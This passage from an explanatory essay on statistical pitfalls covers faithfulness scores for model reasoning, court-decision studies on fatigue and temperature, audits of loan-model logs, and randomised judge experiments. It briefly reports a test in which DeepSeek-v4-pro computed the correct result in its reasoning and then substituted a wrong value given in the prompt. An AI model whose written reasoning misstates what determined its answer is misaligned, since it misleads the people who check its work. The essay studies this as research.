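- A is 1 if the model gave the new correct answer to the edited problem and 0 if it didn't.

Changing a step should change the model's answer if the model works through the steps, but not if it copies an answer given elsewhere in the prompt. Pan and Pan therefore use the average of A as their faithfulness score.

Let E stand for the average over all problems. The product AC is 1 only when the model solved both versions, so E[AC] is the share of problems on which that happened. The effect of scoring only the correctly answered problems is then:

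score on correctly answered problems − score on all problems

= E[AC]/E[C] − E[A]

= (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C]

= Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The last line uses the definition of covariance, a measure of how much two variables rise and fall together. Since C is always 0 or 1, its average is the probability of a correct answer. The result follows from algebra alone, so it holds whatever the reason for the link between A and C. The filter doesn't change the score if A and C are uncorrelated, or if the model answers everything correctly. If A and C are positively correlated, the filter raises the score.

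The table shows an invented example of 100 problems next to Pan and Pan's results for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on 1,000 problems.

| | Invented example | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved both versions | 40 | 299 |
| Solved only the original | 10 | 216 |
| Solved only the edited version | 20 | 208 |
| Solved neither | 30 | 277 |
| Score on all problems | 60% | 50.7% |
| Score on correctly answered problems | 80% | 58.1% |
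| Difference | 20 points | 7.4 points |

In the invented example, the covariance is 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.10. Dividing this by the probability of a correct answer, 0.50, gives 0.20, or 20 points.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for GLM-5.3's gap runs from 4.3 to 10.4 points. Three other models that made mistakes on the original problems had gaps of 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, but Pan and Pan tested each of them on just 100 to 300 problems. Only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant on its own.

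As expected, A and C go together here, because both require accurate arithmetic. A model that follows its own reasoning faithfully but makes an error on the edited problem gets an A of 0. The experiment is good evidence that the filter changes the score, but neither 50.7 nor 58.1 per cent measures faithfulness alone. Pan and Pan warn that A is hard to interpret when the model got the original problem wrong.

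### Difficulty and shortcuts

Pan and Pan describe two mechanisms that could make the filter raise the score. One, which they call difficulty confounding, arises because a model is more likely to fail both versions of a hard problem. Scoring only the correct answers then leaves an easier set of problems, on which the model also tends to do better after the edit. GLM-5.3 solved 75 per cent of the original problems with one editable operation and 36 per cent of those with eight. It scored 92 and 41 per cent on the edited versions.

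To see how much of the gap this might explain, they divided the covariance into two parts:

Cov(A, C) = covariance between the group averages + average covariance within the groups

Each group contains problems with the same number of editable operations. Differences between the groups accounted for 42.8 per cent of the gap, about 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The remaining 4.2 points came from differences within the groups, and the researchers could not determine their cause.

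The 42.8 per cent figure is only a rough guide to the role of difficulty. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 27 to 69 per cent, and the number of operations is an imperfect measure of difficulty. For example, GLM-5.3 did better on edited problems with eleven operations than on those with eight. When the researchers grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share fell to 26.6 per cent.

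The other mechanism is collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both affect, and selecting cases by its value can create an association between those two causes. For example, a model might reach a correct answer by following its written reasoning or by taking a shortcut, such as copying a value from the prompt. Suppose a model follows its reasoning on half of 100 equally difficult problems, and a shortcut works on half of them, independently of whether the model follows its reasoning. Then 25 problems have both routes to the answer, 25 have only reasoning, 25 have only a shortcut and 25 have neither. If either route is enough to give the correct answer, the model solves 75 problems. It followed its reasoning on 50 of those 75, or 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of all 100 problems.

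Counting only solved problems also makes the two routes look related. A shortcut was available for half of the solved problems on which the model followed its reasoning, and for all of those on which it didn't, because the model must have had another way to get the answer.

Comparing equally difficult problems removes confounding by difficulty but not collider bias. In the example, all 100 problems are equally hard, and the filter still adds 17 points. Scoring every problem avoids the filter's bias in both situations.

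Pan and Pan's main results don't show whether collider bias contributed to the gap. Their detection method found no shortcuts under ordinary instructions, but it could miss a model that silently copied a correct value, and 72 per cent of the values planted in the prompts were correct. A simple mathematical model of shortcut use, similar to the example above, predicted gaps 6 to 12 times as large as the observed gaps, so it describes the tested models poorly.

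The filter can remove evidence of hidden influences, as a separate small test shows. The researchers told DeepSeek-v4-pro, another Chinese model, to rely on a value stated in the prompt. On all 12 problems where that value was wrong, the model gave it as the final answer. In one representative response, the model reached the correct result in its written reasoning, then substituted the stated value. An evaluation that scored only correct answers would have discarded all 12 responses, even though they were the clearest evidence that something other than the calculation had determined the answer.

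Scoring only correct answers is reasonable when the claim is about correct answers, but it is an error to present the result as the model's faithfulness in general. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every answer where possible, and otherwise stating which answers the score covers. Their experiment could include every answer because a program could calculate the right response to each edited problem. Most questions in ordinary language don't have a single answer that a program can check.

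### Listing the rules of entry

Someone with a dataset of decisions can look for selection by listing every rule by which a case enters it and asking whether the outcome could affect that rule. For the parole study, the list would include at least these:

- A case has a late position only if the judge hears it before the break. If favourable cases take longer and the judge can anticipate this, the outcome affects the position.
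- The graph uses the first 95 per cent of the data from each session. Whether this matters depends on how the researchers removed the rest.
- The dataset leaves out cases in which the prosecutor and the defence had already reached an agreement, about five a day. The judges approved every one. Lawyers may be more willing to settle when they can predict the ruling, so the expected outcome could affect which cases remain. This would distort the effect of order only if settlements were more common at some positions than at others.

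Meier and colleagues' newer study leaves out postponed cases, so whether a case is counted depends directly on its outcome. Suppose a judge would grant four of every ten requests at any time of day but, when time is short, postpones two of those four. Without the postponed cases, the grant rate at those times is two out of eight, or 25 per cent, instead of 40. Danziger and colleagues ran their regressions both with and without postponed cases and found an effect of order each time, which makes it less likely that their result depends on how they counted postponements.

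For a language model, the list should include what happens to answers that a program can't read. In Pan and Pan's experiment, 72 of GLM-5.3's 1,000 problems had missing or unreadable responses, and 41 of those were among the problems it got wrong. The researchers counted these as failures. Leaving them out reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.1 points. The list should also cover whether the auditor reruns failed requests, whether the system passes difficult cases to a person, and whether the study keeps only the items on which a hint changed the model's answer.

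Suppose an auditor sends a bank's model 100 loan applications, each in two versions that differ only in the applicant's religion. The model approves 60 applications in the first version and rejects 40. In the second version, it approves 50, rejects 30 and refers 20 to a human colleague. If the auditor counts only clear decisions, the approval rates are 60 per cent and 62.5 per cent, and the second religion seems to have a slight advantage. But the second version's final approval rate is 50 per cent if the bank rejects all 20 referred applications, and 70 per cent if it accepts them all. The auditor needs to know what the bank did with those 20 applications before deciding which religion was at a disadvantage.

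## Adjustment, data errors and replication in larger court datasets

Larger court datasets let researchers adjust for many more of the differences between early and late cases. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, analysed 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges in a large American city. At an arraignment, a defendant's first court hearing after arrest, the judge either releases the defendant unconditionally until the next hearing or imposes a restriction, usually bail. The judges released 58 per cent of defendants. Only about 7 per cent of those given bail could pay it at the hearing, so most were jailed.

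The court's routine avoids some of the problems with the parole study. Judges broke for lunch and dinner at set times, so they couldn't end a session early when a difficult case came up, and they generally knew nothing about a case until the hearing began. The court heard cases roughly in order of arrest, because the law requires an arraignment within 24 hours. This isn't random assignment, since people arrested at midnight may differ from those arrested at noon.

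The release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., and by almost 10 between 5 and 6.30 p.m. The share of felonies (serious crimes), the type of defence lawyer and the courtroom also varied with the time of day, and the researchers attribute most of the drop to this changing case mix. After adjusting for it, they estimate that moving every morning case from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. would lower the release rate by about 6 points, and that moving every early-evening case from 6 p.m. to 9.15 p.m. would have a similar effect. Time made no apparent difference in the sessions after lunch and after dinner. The adjusted figures are least certain at the start of each session, when there were few cases. The raw rate fell fastest around then, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the drop the case mix explains.

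Release rates did not recover after meals. They were 0.5 points higher in the half-hour after lunch than in the half-hour before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 3, which excludes a recovery of 6 points. This comparison relies less on adjustment, because small delays decide whether a case comes up just before or just after lunch, and the two groups of defendants looked alike. If hunger or tiredness had caused the decline before lunch, 75 minutes of food and rest should have reversed it. The researchers also expected tired judges to agree with the prosecutor more often, because agreeing is easier, but the rate of agreement barely changed during sessions.

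### Doubly robust adjustment

Shroff and Vamvourellis used doubly robust estimation, which combines a model of when each kind of case comes up with a model of how judges decide it. The method gives the right answer if either model is correct.

Suppose a court hears 100 felony cases and 100 misdemeanours, which are less serious. Judges release 30 per cent of felony defendants and 70 per cent of the others at any hour, but 80 of the felonies and only 20 of the misdemeanours come up late. The release rate is then 62 per cent early and 38 per cent late, although the hour has no effect. If the judges had heard all 200 cases late, they would have released 50 per cent. An analyst can recover this figure in four steps:

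1. Estimate each case's chance of coming up late. Here it is 0.8 for felonies and 0.2 for misdemeanours.
2. Predict each case's chance of release if it comes up late.
3. Average these predictions over all 200 cases, including those that came up early.
4. For each case that really did come up late, subtract the prediction from the outcome (1 for release, 0 for bail) and divide by the chance from step 1. Add up the results, divide by 200, and add this correction to the average from step 3.

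If the analyst gets step 2 wrong by ignoring the charge and predicting 38 per cent for everyone, step 4 repairs the mistake. Judges released 24 of the late felony defendants, 6.4 fewer than predicted, and 14 of the late misdemeanour defendants, 6.4 more than predicted. The correction is

(−6.4/0.8 + 6.4/0.2) / 200 = (−8 + 32) / 200 = 12 points,

and 38 + 12 is 50 per cent. If the analyst instead predicts releases correctly but gives every case a 0.5 chance of coming up late, the prediction errors within each group add up to zero. The correction is then zero, and the average from step 3 is already 50 per cent.

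Time of day can take any value, so Shroff and Vamvourellis used a more general version of the method from Kennedy, Ma and colleagues' *Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects* (2015). This version replaces the chance of a case coming up late with an estimate of how common each kind of case is at each time, and smooths the results into a curve.

No version of the method can adjust for a confounder missing from the data. If the court's records leave out the charge, the analyst has to predict 38 per cent for everyone and use a 0.5 chance for every case, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 38 per cent, however many cases the court hears. Shroff and Vamvourellis suggest that a real effect of fatigue could be hidden if more rude defendants came up at 3 p.m. than at 5 p.m. and judges thought them less likely to return to court. Shroff and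 Vamvourellis think a confounder is unlikely to have cancelled out fatigue almost exactly in the sessions with no decline. They also repeated the analysis with many more variables, including education and employment, and got nearly the same curves, but none of these variables measured rudeness.

The data also leave out cases that ended at arraignment because the court dismissed the charges or the defendant pleaded guilty. As with the settled cases missing from the parole data, this biases the results if such endings are more common at some times than at others. Adjusting for the charge may remove only part of the bias.

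### Traffic courts, nurses and military doctors

*The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) covers the traffic cases that closed in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2019 and 2020. Most drivers never had a hearing, but about 16,500 charges reached a judge, who typically spent about a minute on an arraignment. The court's recording system logged when each hearing started, so the researchers could calculate how long the judge had been sitting.

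After adjustment for the type of charge, the judge, the number of charges, the plea and whether the driver had a lawyer, the chance that the judge dismissed a charge at an arraignment fell from around 30 per cent at the start of a session to under 18 per cent at the end. Fines did not change with time, nor did dismissals at trial, though fewer than 1,800 charges went to trial.

The judges heard cases in the order clerks processed them. Court staff said this order was random, but Israeli officials had said the same of the parole hearings, where prisoners with lawyers came up earlier. If the Arkansas clerks process early arrivals first, a well-prepared driver who arrives early with a receipt for fixing a broken light may have both a better case and an earlier hearing. The article also gives two different totals for the number of cases, and one sentence in its conclusion states the main result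 backwards. These errors don't change the estimate, but they are a good reason for someone else to check the analysis.

Patterns by time of day can be misleading. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses on a Swedish medical helpline who rate how urgently callers need care. The nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3 per cent at around 6 p.m. and 21.1 per cent at around midnight. People who ring at midnight may be sicker, and their local clinics are closed, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that tired nurses were being more cautious.

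The researchers therefore compared nurses working at the same time. In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift overlapped with nurses who had just started, and the helpline distributed calls among them almost at random. The first group had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and the second for 0.6 hours. Across 9,648 calls, the nurses who had worked longer gave ratings 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations (95 per cent interval from about 0 to 0.1). In a separate comparison, nurses gave slightly lower ratings before a break than after it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

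Andersson and colleagues report that their data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. This figure depends heavily on the effect sizes they allowed for. For the ratings, they treated effects of 10 points as plausible on a scale only 4 points long, so a small difference counted as strong evidence of no effect. If they had instead assumed that any effect would be around a fifth of a standard deviation, the size the study was designed to detect, the difference between the shifts would have been roughly neutral evidence. The interval is a better guide, and it rules out a large effect but not a very small one.

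In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) compared doctors' decisions by time of day. In two million visits to Israeli military clinics, doctors granted sick leave in 12.4 per cent of visits between 8 and 9 a.m. and 8.0 per cent between 4 and 5 p.m. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3 to 3.0 per cent between the same hours. The researchers interpret both trends as signs of decision fatigue, but they had no data on how ill the soldiers were. Soldiers who wake up with a fever may go to the clinic early, which would also make sick leave less common later in the day. The large sample makes the percentages very precise but doesn't remove this confounder.

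It is also unclear what result would have counted against a fatigue effect. Gutman and colleagues included antibiotics for respiratory infections and X-rays for back pain because earlier research had linked such decisions to fatigue, but neither showed a consistent trend. They suggest that sick leave fell because tired doctors make choices that suit the military. A rise would have been just as easy to explain, since granting sick leave may be the quickest way to end a visit. Andersson and colleagues criticise the whole literature for this flexibility.

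How busy a doctor is at a given moment is a separate factor from how long the doctor has worked. Handel (2026) compares each emergency physician's decisions across similar patients and reports that physicians admit 28 per cent more patients when their cognitive load is in its highest tenth than when it is in its lowest.

### Temperature and asylum decisions

The weather on the day of a hearing seems much closer to random than the order of cases. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and decisions*, matched about 207,000 US asylum cases from 2000 to 2004 with local weather records. They concluded that an extra 10°F of outdoor heat lowered the chance of asylum by 1.075 percentage points, or 6.55 per cent of the average grant rate, even though the judges worked in climate-controlled buildings. Their controls included the judge, the applicant's nationality, the year and the city-month combination,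 so the regression effectively compared hot July days in Chicago with cooler July days in Chicago. Courts set hearing dates long in advance, so it looked plausible that the temperature on a given day was unrelated to which cases were heard.

Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found serious errors in the data:

- Seven courts had readings from faraway cities. The court in Arlington, Virginia, for example, had data from Arlington, Texas.
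- The temperatures were averages for 6 a.m. to 4 p.m. Greenwich time. In winter, that is 1 a.m. to 11 a.m. in New York and 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. in Los Angeles.
- All 47,555 cases from 2001 were missing, because there were no carbon monoxide readings for that year and the regression included air pollution.
- Applicants had withdrawn or abandoned 27 per cent of the cases, and the dataset counted these as refusals.

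Spamann corrected the errors in stages and then added more years. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Version of the analysis | Change in grant rate per extra 10°F (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2000–2004 | −1.07 | 0.27 |
| Correct locations and local time | −0.67 | 0.27 |
| Only nearby pollution readings, with cases that lack them restored | −0.48 | 0.24 |
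| New data from government agencies | −0.48 | 0.29 |
| Only cases that a judge decided | −0.39 | 0.36 |
| Same analysis for 1990–2019 | +0.27 | 0.14 |
| Hearing dates instead of completion dates, and fiscal years | +0.30 | 0.13 |

The corrected 95 per cent interval for 2000–2004 runs from −1.12 to 0.34, which includes zero and the original estimate of −1.075. The corrected data therefore no longer support the original claim, though they don't refute it. The 1990–2019 data cover 606,754 rulings and are much more informative. Spamann's most cautious interval for them runs from −0.01 to 0.82, so an effect of −1.075 is very unlikely over that period. He doesn't conclude that heat makes judges more generous, because the interval includes zero, if barely, and he had little reason to expect an effect in either direction.

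The change of dates in the last row matters because the original dataset recorded when each case was formally completed. In 40 per cent of the cases that judges decided, the completion date was after the last hearing, and judges can choose when to finish a written decision. *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (Roodman, 2025) recounts Spamann's suggestion that judges who dislike refusing people to their face may put refusals in writing later, and may catch up on paperwork when it is too hot to go outside. Refusals would then be more common on hot days in the dataset even if the heat had never changed a decision.

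Heyes and Saberian replied with *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022), which corrected the locations, the time zones and the coding of withdrawn cases but described the results as "qualitatively unchanged". That conclusion depended on a new decision to exclude Chinese applicants, who made up a quarter of the sample. The estimate was −0.97 (standard error 0.48) without them and would have been −0.37 (standard error 0.38) with them. Heyes and Saberian argued that many Chinese applicants came under special rules for people fleeing forced abortion or sterilisation, which had different criteria and an annual cap of 1,000 grants. They accepted that the effect does not extend to the decades before and after their sample.

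Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the dispute and sided with Spamann. He found the case for leaving out Chinese applicants weak. He takes the argument to be that judges had less discretion in these cases, so heat should have had little effect on their decisions. But the method in the reply gives a strong positive effect for Chinese applicants alone, which would have to be roughly +1.5 points for the two groups to average −0.37. Judges also clearly used discretion, since one granted asylum to none of the Chinese applicants and another to 90 per cent.

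Evidence from other courts is mixed. Spamann analysed 471,897 federal sentencing decisions and estimated that a 10°F increase in temperature raised the chance of prison by 0.12 points, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.35. Heyes and Saberian had also reported that heat reduced parole grants in California, and their corrected estimate for 2012–15 was −3.57 points. When Roodman applied the same method to 2016–19, he got −0.42, with a standard error of 0.78. According to his review, researchers in Texas and India found harsher outcomes on hot days, while a study in New South Wales found essentially no effect.

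Roodman concludes that the only viable explanation for all the results is what he calls filtration, in which researchers, referees and editors favour striking results, intentionally or not. He recalls a 1957 paper in which LaMont Cole analysed random numbers as if they were the metabolic rate of a unicorn. Cole found no daily rhythm at first, but one appeared after he made some reasonable-sounding adjustments.

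Filtration is a convincing explanation for the revised asylum estimate, which is only two standard errors from zero and depends on an exclusion that Heyes and Saberian had not used before. The California result is harder to attribute to chance, because the corrected estimate for 2012–15 is more than four standard errors from zero. The parole board's practices may have changed after 2015, or the regression may have left out something else that varied with the weather.

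### Why the original analysis passed its tests

In placebo tests, Heyes and Saberian had replaced the day's temperature with one that should not have affected the judge, such as the temperature a day later or at the most distant weather station. The effect largely disappeared, as it should if the heat that day was the cause. In robustness tests, they changed details of the analysis, for example by using 24-hour averages or leaving out winter cases, and the effect remained.

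A placebo test, which replaces the day's temperature with another day's, can reveal some confounders. If hot weeks brought weaker cases to court, the next day's temperature would also predict today's rulings. But as Roodman points out, passing the test doesn't distinguish a real effect from a chance pattern. If judges happened to refuse more people on hot days between 2000 and 2004 for reasons unrelated to heat, using another day's temperature would remove that correlation, just as it would remove one caused by heat.

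The robustness tests did not reveal the errors because they all used the same faulty dataset. Changing the controls does not correct data that assigns Texas weather to a court in Virginia.

Random errors in measuring a cause usually make a real effect look weaker, here because some hot days are recorded as cool and some cool days as hot. If the effect were real, correcting the locations and hours should have strengthened the estimate. Instead, the corrections reduced it by more than a third, which is more like what happens when errors have added to a chance pattern.

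The researchers may also have filtered their results by choosing temperature as the main factor. Their regression included six weather and three pollution variables, and they had emphasised pollution in related work. Roodman thinks they may have tried all nine and written about the strongest. If all nine were irrelevant and independent of one another, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold is 37 per cent. Nine attempts would rarely produce an estimate nearly four standard errors from zero, as the original was, but they could easily produce an estimate two standard errors away.

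### Rerunning, reanalysing and extending a study

Roodman uses the economist Michael Clemens's distinction between verification, reanalysis and extension. Each tests different conditions for inferring a hidden influence.

Verification means applying the same method to the same data. Spamann ran the published code and reproduced the published estimate, errors included. He found the errors by checking whether the data and code matched the article's description. This kind of check tests whether the variables measure what they are named for. If "temperature" comes from the wrong state and "refusal" includes withdrawals, the association may not be between heat and judges' decisions.

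Reanalysis means applying a different method to the same cases, or to others from the same population. Which condition it tests depends on what changes. The parole researchers tested independent assignment by adding legal representation to their regression, and tested for selection by running it with and without postponed cases. Calculating standard errors differently tests whether the association is larger than chance would produce. In the asylum data, all the cases heard in one city on one day shared the same weather, and New York alone had a quarter of the cases, so 200,000 cases provided far fewer than 200,000 separate tests of the effect of heat.

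Extension means applying the same method to a new population, such as cases from other years. It is the best protection against chance patterns, which are unlikely to recur in new data, but confounding can recur as reliably as a real effect. Andersson and colleagues saw apparent fatigue over the day both in a pilot sample of 203,100 calls and in their main data, probably because the mix of callers changed in the same way each time. A failed extension can also be ambiguous, because a real effect might be limited to one period. Heyes and Saberian gave no reason why heat would affect only non-Chinese applicants in 2000–2004.

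None of these methods shows whether the judges omitted the factor from their reasons. For that, someone has to read the rulings.

### Checking the logs of an AI system

Someone auditing a bank's loan model from its logs can make all of these mistakes. Suppose the log uses the status "not approved" both for applications that the model rejected and for those that customers abandoned. The model approves 60 per cent of completed applications at any hour, but customers abandon 10 per cent of applications in the morning and 30 per cent in the evening. The approval rate in the log falls from 54 to 42 per cent over the day, so the model seems to become stricter, although only the customers' behaviour has changed.

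Timestamps need the same care. Servers commonly record times in UTC, which is eight hours ahead of San Francisco in winter, so an application sent from there at 5 p.m. is logged at 1 a.m. the next day. The log may also show when an employee confirmed a decision instead of when the model made it. If staff confirm most rejections on Fridays, the model will look harsher on Fridays even if its decisions don't depend on the day.

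Comparing a random sample of log entries with the original applications is an easy way to find such errors. The original asylum analysis covered 43 cities. If seven had the wrong data, a random check of ten cities would have had about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of the seven.

The log should also identify the exact version of the model behind each decision. Suppose members of one religion have a lower approval rate in March but not in September, after the developer updated the model. The gap in March may have been due to chance, or the update may have removed a real influence. The auditor can find out by testing the March version on new applications if it is still available. If the developer has withdrawn it, the auditor has to rely on the log alone.

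Choosing the analysis in advance limits filtration. Andersson and colleagues explored their pilot data first, and a journal accepted their plan before they had access to the data for the main test. An auditor could explore the first six months of a log, write a plan, and ask a colleague to withhold the next six months until the plan is final. The plan should specify which outcomes count as approval, which timestamp to use, which applications to leave out and how to treat repeated applications from the same customer. Without a plan, three definitions of approval, four time periods and five ways of grouping applicants give the auditor 60 ways to test a single suspicion. If a gap appears only when one group of applicants is left out, the auditor may have a good reason for leaving them out, but that reason will be much more convincing if it was in the plan before anyone had seen the gap.

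## Random assignment of an irrelevant factor to judges and to language models

Researchers who work with court records cannot control the order of cases or the weather. Holger Spamann, who found the errors in the asylum data, had avoided this problem in an earlier experiment. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They randomly assigned each judge one of four versions of the case file.

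The case closely followed that of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting the crimes of Bosnian Serb forces, and its appeals chamber overturned the conviction in 2013. The only legal question for the judges in the experiment was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the atrocities or whether any substantial help is enough. They received a statement of facts, a brief from each side, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision. They then affirmed or reversed the conviction and wrote brief reasons.

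Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant independently, in a 2 × 2 design. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the others received one that supported an acquittal. The two fictitious defendants differed in ways that have no bearing on what the statute requires. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which reports a later run of the experiment on language models, describes both men. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

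The judges' affirmance rates for the two men differed by 45 percentage points, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal arguments and policy, but not the defendant's characteristics.

This is the clearest example of a hidden influence on human judges, because Spamann and Klöhn observed both the influence and its omission from the judges' reasons. Defendants were assigned at random, so judges who were lenient or had missed lunch were as likely to receive Vuković as Horvat, which satisfies the condition of independent assignment. In a small group, one defendant may still get more of the lenient judges by luck. A confidence interval accounts for this, but not for the bias that arises when a clerk schedules prisoners without lawyers last. Spamann and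 Klöhn also had each judge's reasons for the decision, which the parole and asylum datasets lacked.

### How much 31 judges can show

Spamann and Klöhn's original abstract gives a sample of 32 judges and a probability below 1 per cent that chance alone would produce so large a gap. Their later data cover 31 judges and correct three decisions in which the judge had chosen to reverse the conviction but written reasons for affirming it. These counts of convictions upheld follow from the comparisons that Posner and Saran made using the corrected data:

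| | Horvat | Vuković | Both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent for conviction | 4 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Precedent for acquittal | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Both precedents | 9 of 16 (56%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 23 of 31 (74%) |

The gap between the defendants is now 93 − 56 = 37 points. Its standard error is approximately

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 16 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 15) = 0.14,

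or 14 points, so a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 10 to 64 points. Newcombe's formula, which works better for small groups, gives 6 to 61. The effect is probably real, but the data can't show whether it is modest or enormous.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the six judges who reversed Horvat's conviction despite a precedent against him. With the other precedent, the two defendants did almost equally badly. If two of those six judges had affirmed, the gap would have been 25 points and the rough interval would have included zero.

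Correcting the three decisions was reasonable, since a judge who argued for affirming but recorded the opposite decision probably clicked the wrong box. But the correction uses the reasons to infer the decisions in a study of whether the reasons account for the decisions. The gap is large with or without the correction.

Each judge saw only one defendant, so the experiment mainly supports a claim about the average. But the reasoning that Dawid and colleagues applied to Ann's headache gives a narrow range for individual judges. Of every 100 judges like these, about 93 would uphold Vuković's conviction and about 44 would reverse Horvat's. Between 37 and 44 of the 93 would therefore have reversed if they had received Horvat instead. For a judge who upheld Vuković's conviction, the probability that the choice of defendant made the difference is between 40 and 47 per cent. The range is narrow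 because almost every judge upheld that conviction, but the calculation assumes that the rates in the table are exact, and they are far from exact.

### Two defendants who differ in several ways

Random assignment can show that something in the file mattered, but not which part of it. Horvat and Vuković differ in nationality, remorse, conduct after the war and respect for the court. The details of the crimes seem to differ too. In Horvat's version, the atrocities were in Mostar and Ahmići, whereas the forces that the real Perišić supported carried out the much better known massacre at Srebrenica. Judges may therefore have reacted to differences in the crimes rather than in the defendants.

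The contrast therefore meets the fourth condition only if the factor is all the differences between the two files taken together, rather than sympathy. Posner and Saran add that remorse might not be legally irrelevant, because a judge could treat it as a sign that the defendant never had a guilty mind. None of the judges gave this as a reason.

The experiment would also need a remorseful Serb and an unrepentant Croat to separate nationality from remorse. Four defendants and two precedents would make eight versions of the file, leaving about four judges for each. An auditor of a language model can instead edit one feature at a time across thousands of files.

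### The same design with other judges

In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave the war crimes case to judges in Zhejiang province. The judges upheld Vuković's conviction in 20 of 23 cases (87 per cent) and Horvat's in 16 of 25 (64 per cent). The 23-point gap is in the same direction as in the American experiment, but its rough confidence interval is about 0 to 46 points.

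Four more judges finished the experiment but withdrew their data after learning what the researchers were studying. Random assignment does not protect against this kind of selection. The gap among all 52 judges could have been from 10 to 32 points, depending on which defendants these four had received and how they had ruled.

Some of the Chinese judges received a much stronger precedent, the real decision overturning Perišić's conviction, with the names and some facts changed. Six of the ten who received it (60 per cent) reversed the conviction they were reviewing, compared with 14 and 18 per cent of those who received the two precedents from the American experiment. Both of those precedents were weak. One favoured acquittal only in a remark that wasn't necessary to its outcome, and the other concerned an officer in the same organisation as the perpetrators. The American judges' apparent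 indifference to precedent may therefore be mostly due to the weakness of these two precedents.

Only 29 per cent of the Chinese judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons, so for many of the others it may have been a hidden influence. But China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite most earlier decisions, so a judge could have followed the precedent knowingly and left it out to comply. No such rule explains the American judges' silence about the defendant, and they may not have noticed that he affected them.

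The Chinese experiment was part of a larger project. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) covers 299 judges from seven countries. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant attributes and of an arbitrary sentence length planted in the file.

In a more ordinary case, by contrast, Klerman and Spamann (2022) found no evidence that sympathy affected judges' rulings (*Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*). In a preregistered experiment, they gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied when a passenger injured in a car accident sued the driver, a friend. Nebraska law allowed the full $750,000 for pain and similar losses, while Kansas law capped the award at $250,000. The researchers made one party more likeable than the other, for example by changing a paramedic into a drug dealer.

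In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) report that these judges chose the legally correct state 52 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. Something other than the intended legal answer must have determined many of the rulings, but the experiment doesn't show what. Some judges may have used the discretion that one of the two legal tests allowed them.

Irrelevant factors may have had more influence in the war crimes case because it was so unfamiliar. The trial judgment alone ran to roughly 164,000 words, too long to read in 55 minutes. The result may also be partly due to chance. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments, in particular those with real judges, plausibly generalise to courts. Both American experiments used real judges and detailed files, yet they produced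 different results on sympathy. The evidence therefore supports a claim about one unusual case much better than a claim about judges in general.

### Law students and GPT-4o

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) repeated the war crimes experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools and got the opposite result. The students' decisions depended on the precedent and not on the defendant.

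Posner and Saran then gave the case to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. It received the facts and briefs unchanged, but the trial judgment and precedent were too long, so it worked from summaries that it had produced beforehand. They ran each of the four versions 25 times, making 100 runs, and asked for a decision and a one-paragraph explanation. The shares of convictions upheld were:

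| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | 56% | 77% | 90% |
| Vuković | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Precedent for conviction | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Precedent for acquittal | 86% | 60% | 76% |

GPT-4o followed the precedent, though less closely than the students did. It upheld Horvat's conviction slightly more often than Vuković's, but this 6-point difference is well within the variation between runs. It upheld most convictions even when the precedent pointed towards acquittal, perhaps because appeal courts usually affirm and its training text reflects this.

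None of the three groups mentioned sympathy in their reasons. GPT-4o cited the precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations, compared with 61 per cent for the judges and 63 per cent for the students. Someone who read only the explanations would have found legal argument everywhere and couldn't have told that the defendant had affected the judges but not the students or the model. It took the randomised comparison to reveal that. (When silence about a factor amounts to omission is a separate question.)

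### What repeated runs sample

Posner and Saran gave each run a seed, a number meant to fix the model's random choices so that the same input produces the same output. They used the same 25 seeds for all four versions of the case. When they repeated the experiment with the same seeds, 24 of the 100 decisions were different, although the overall pattern did not change.

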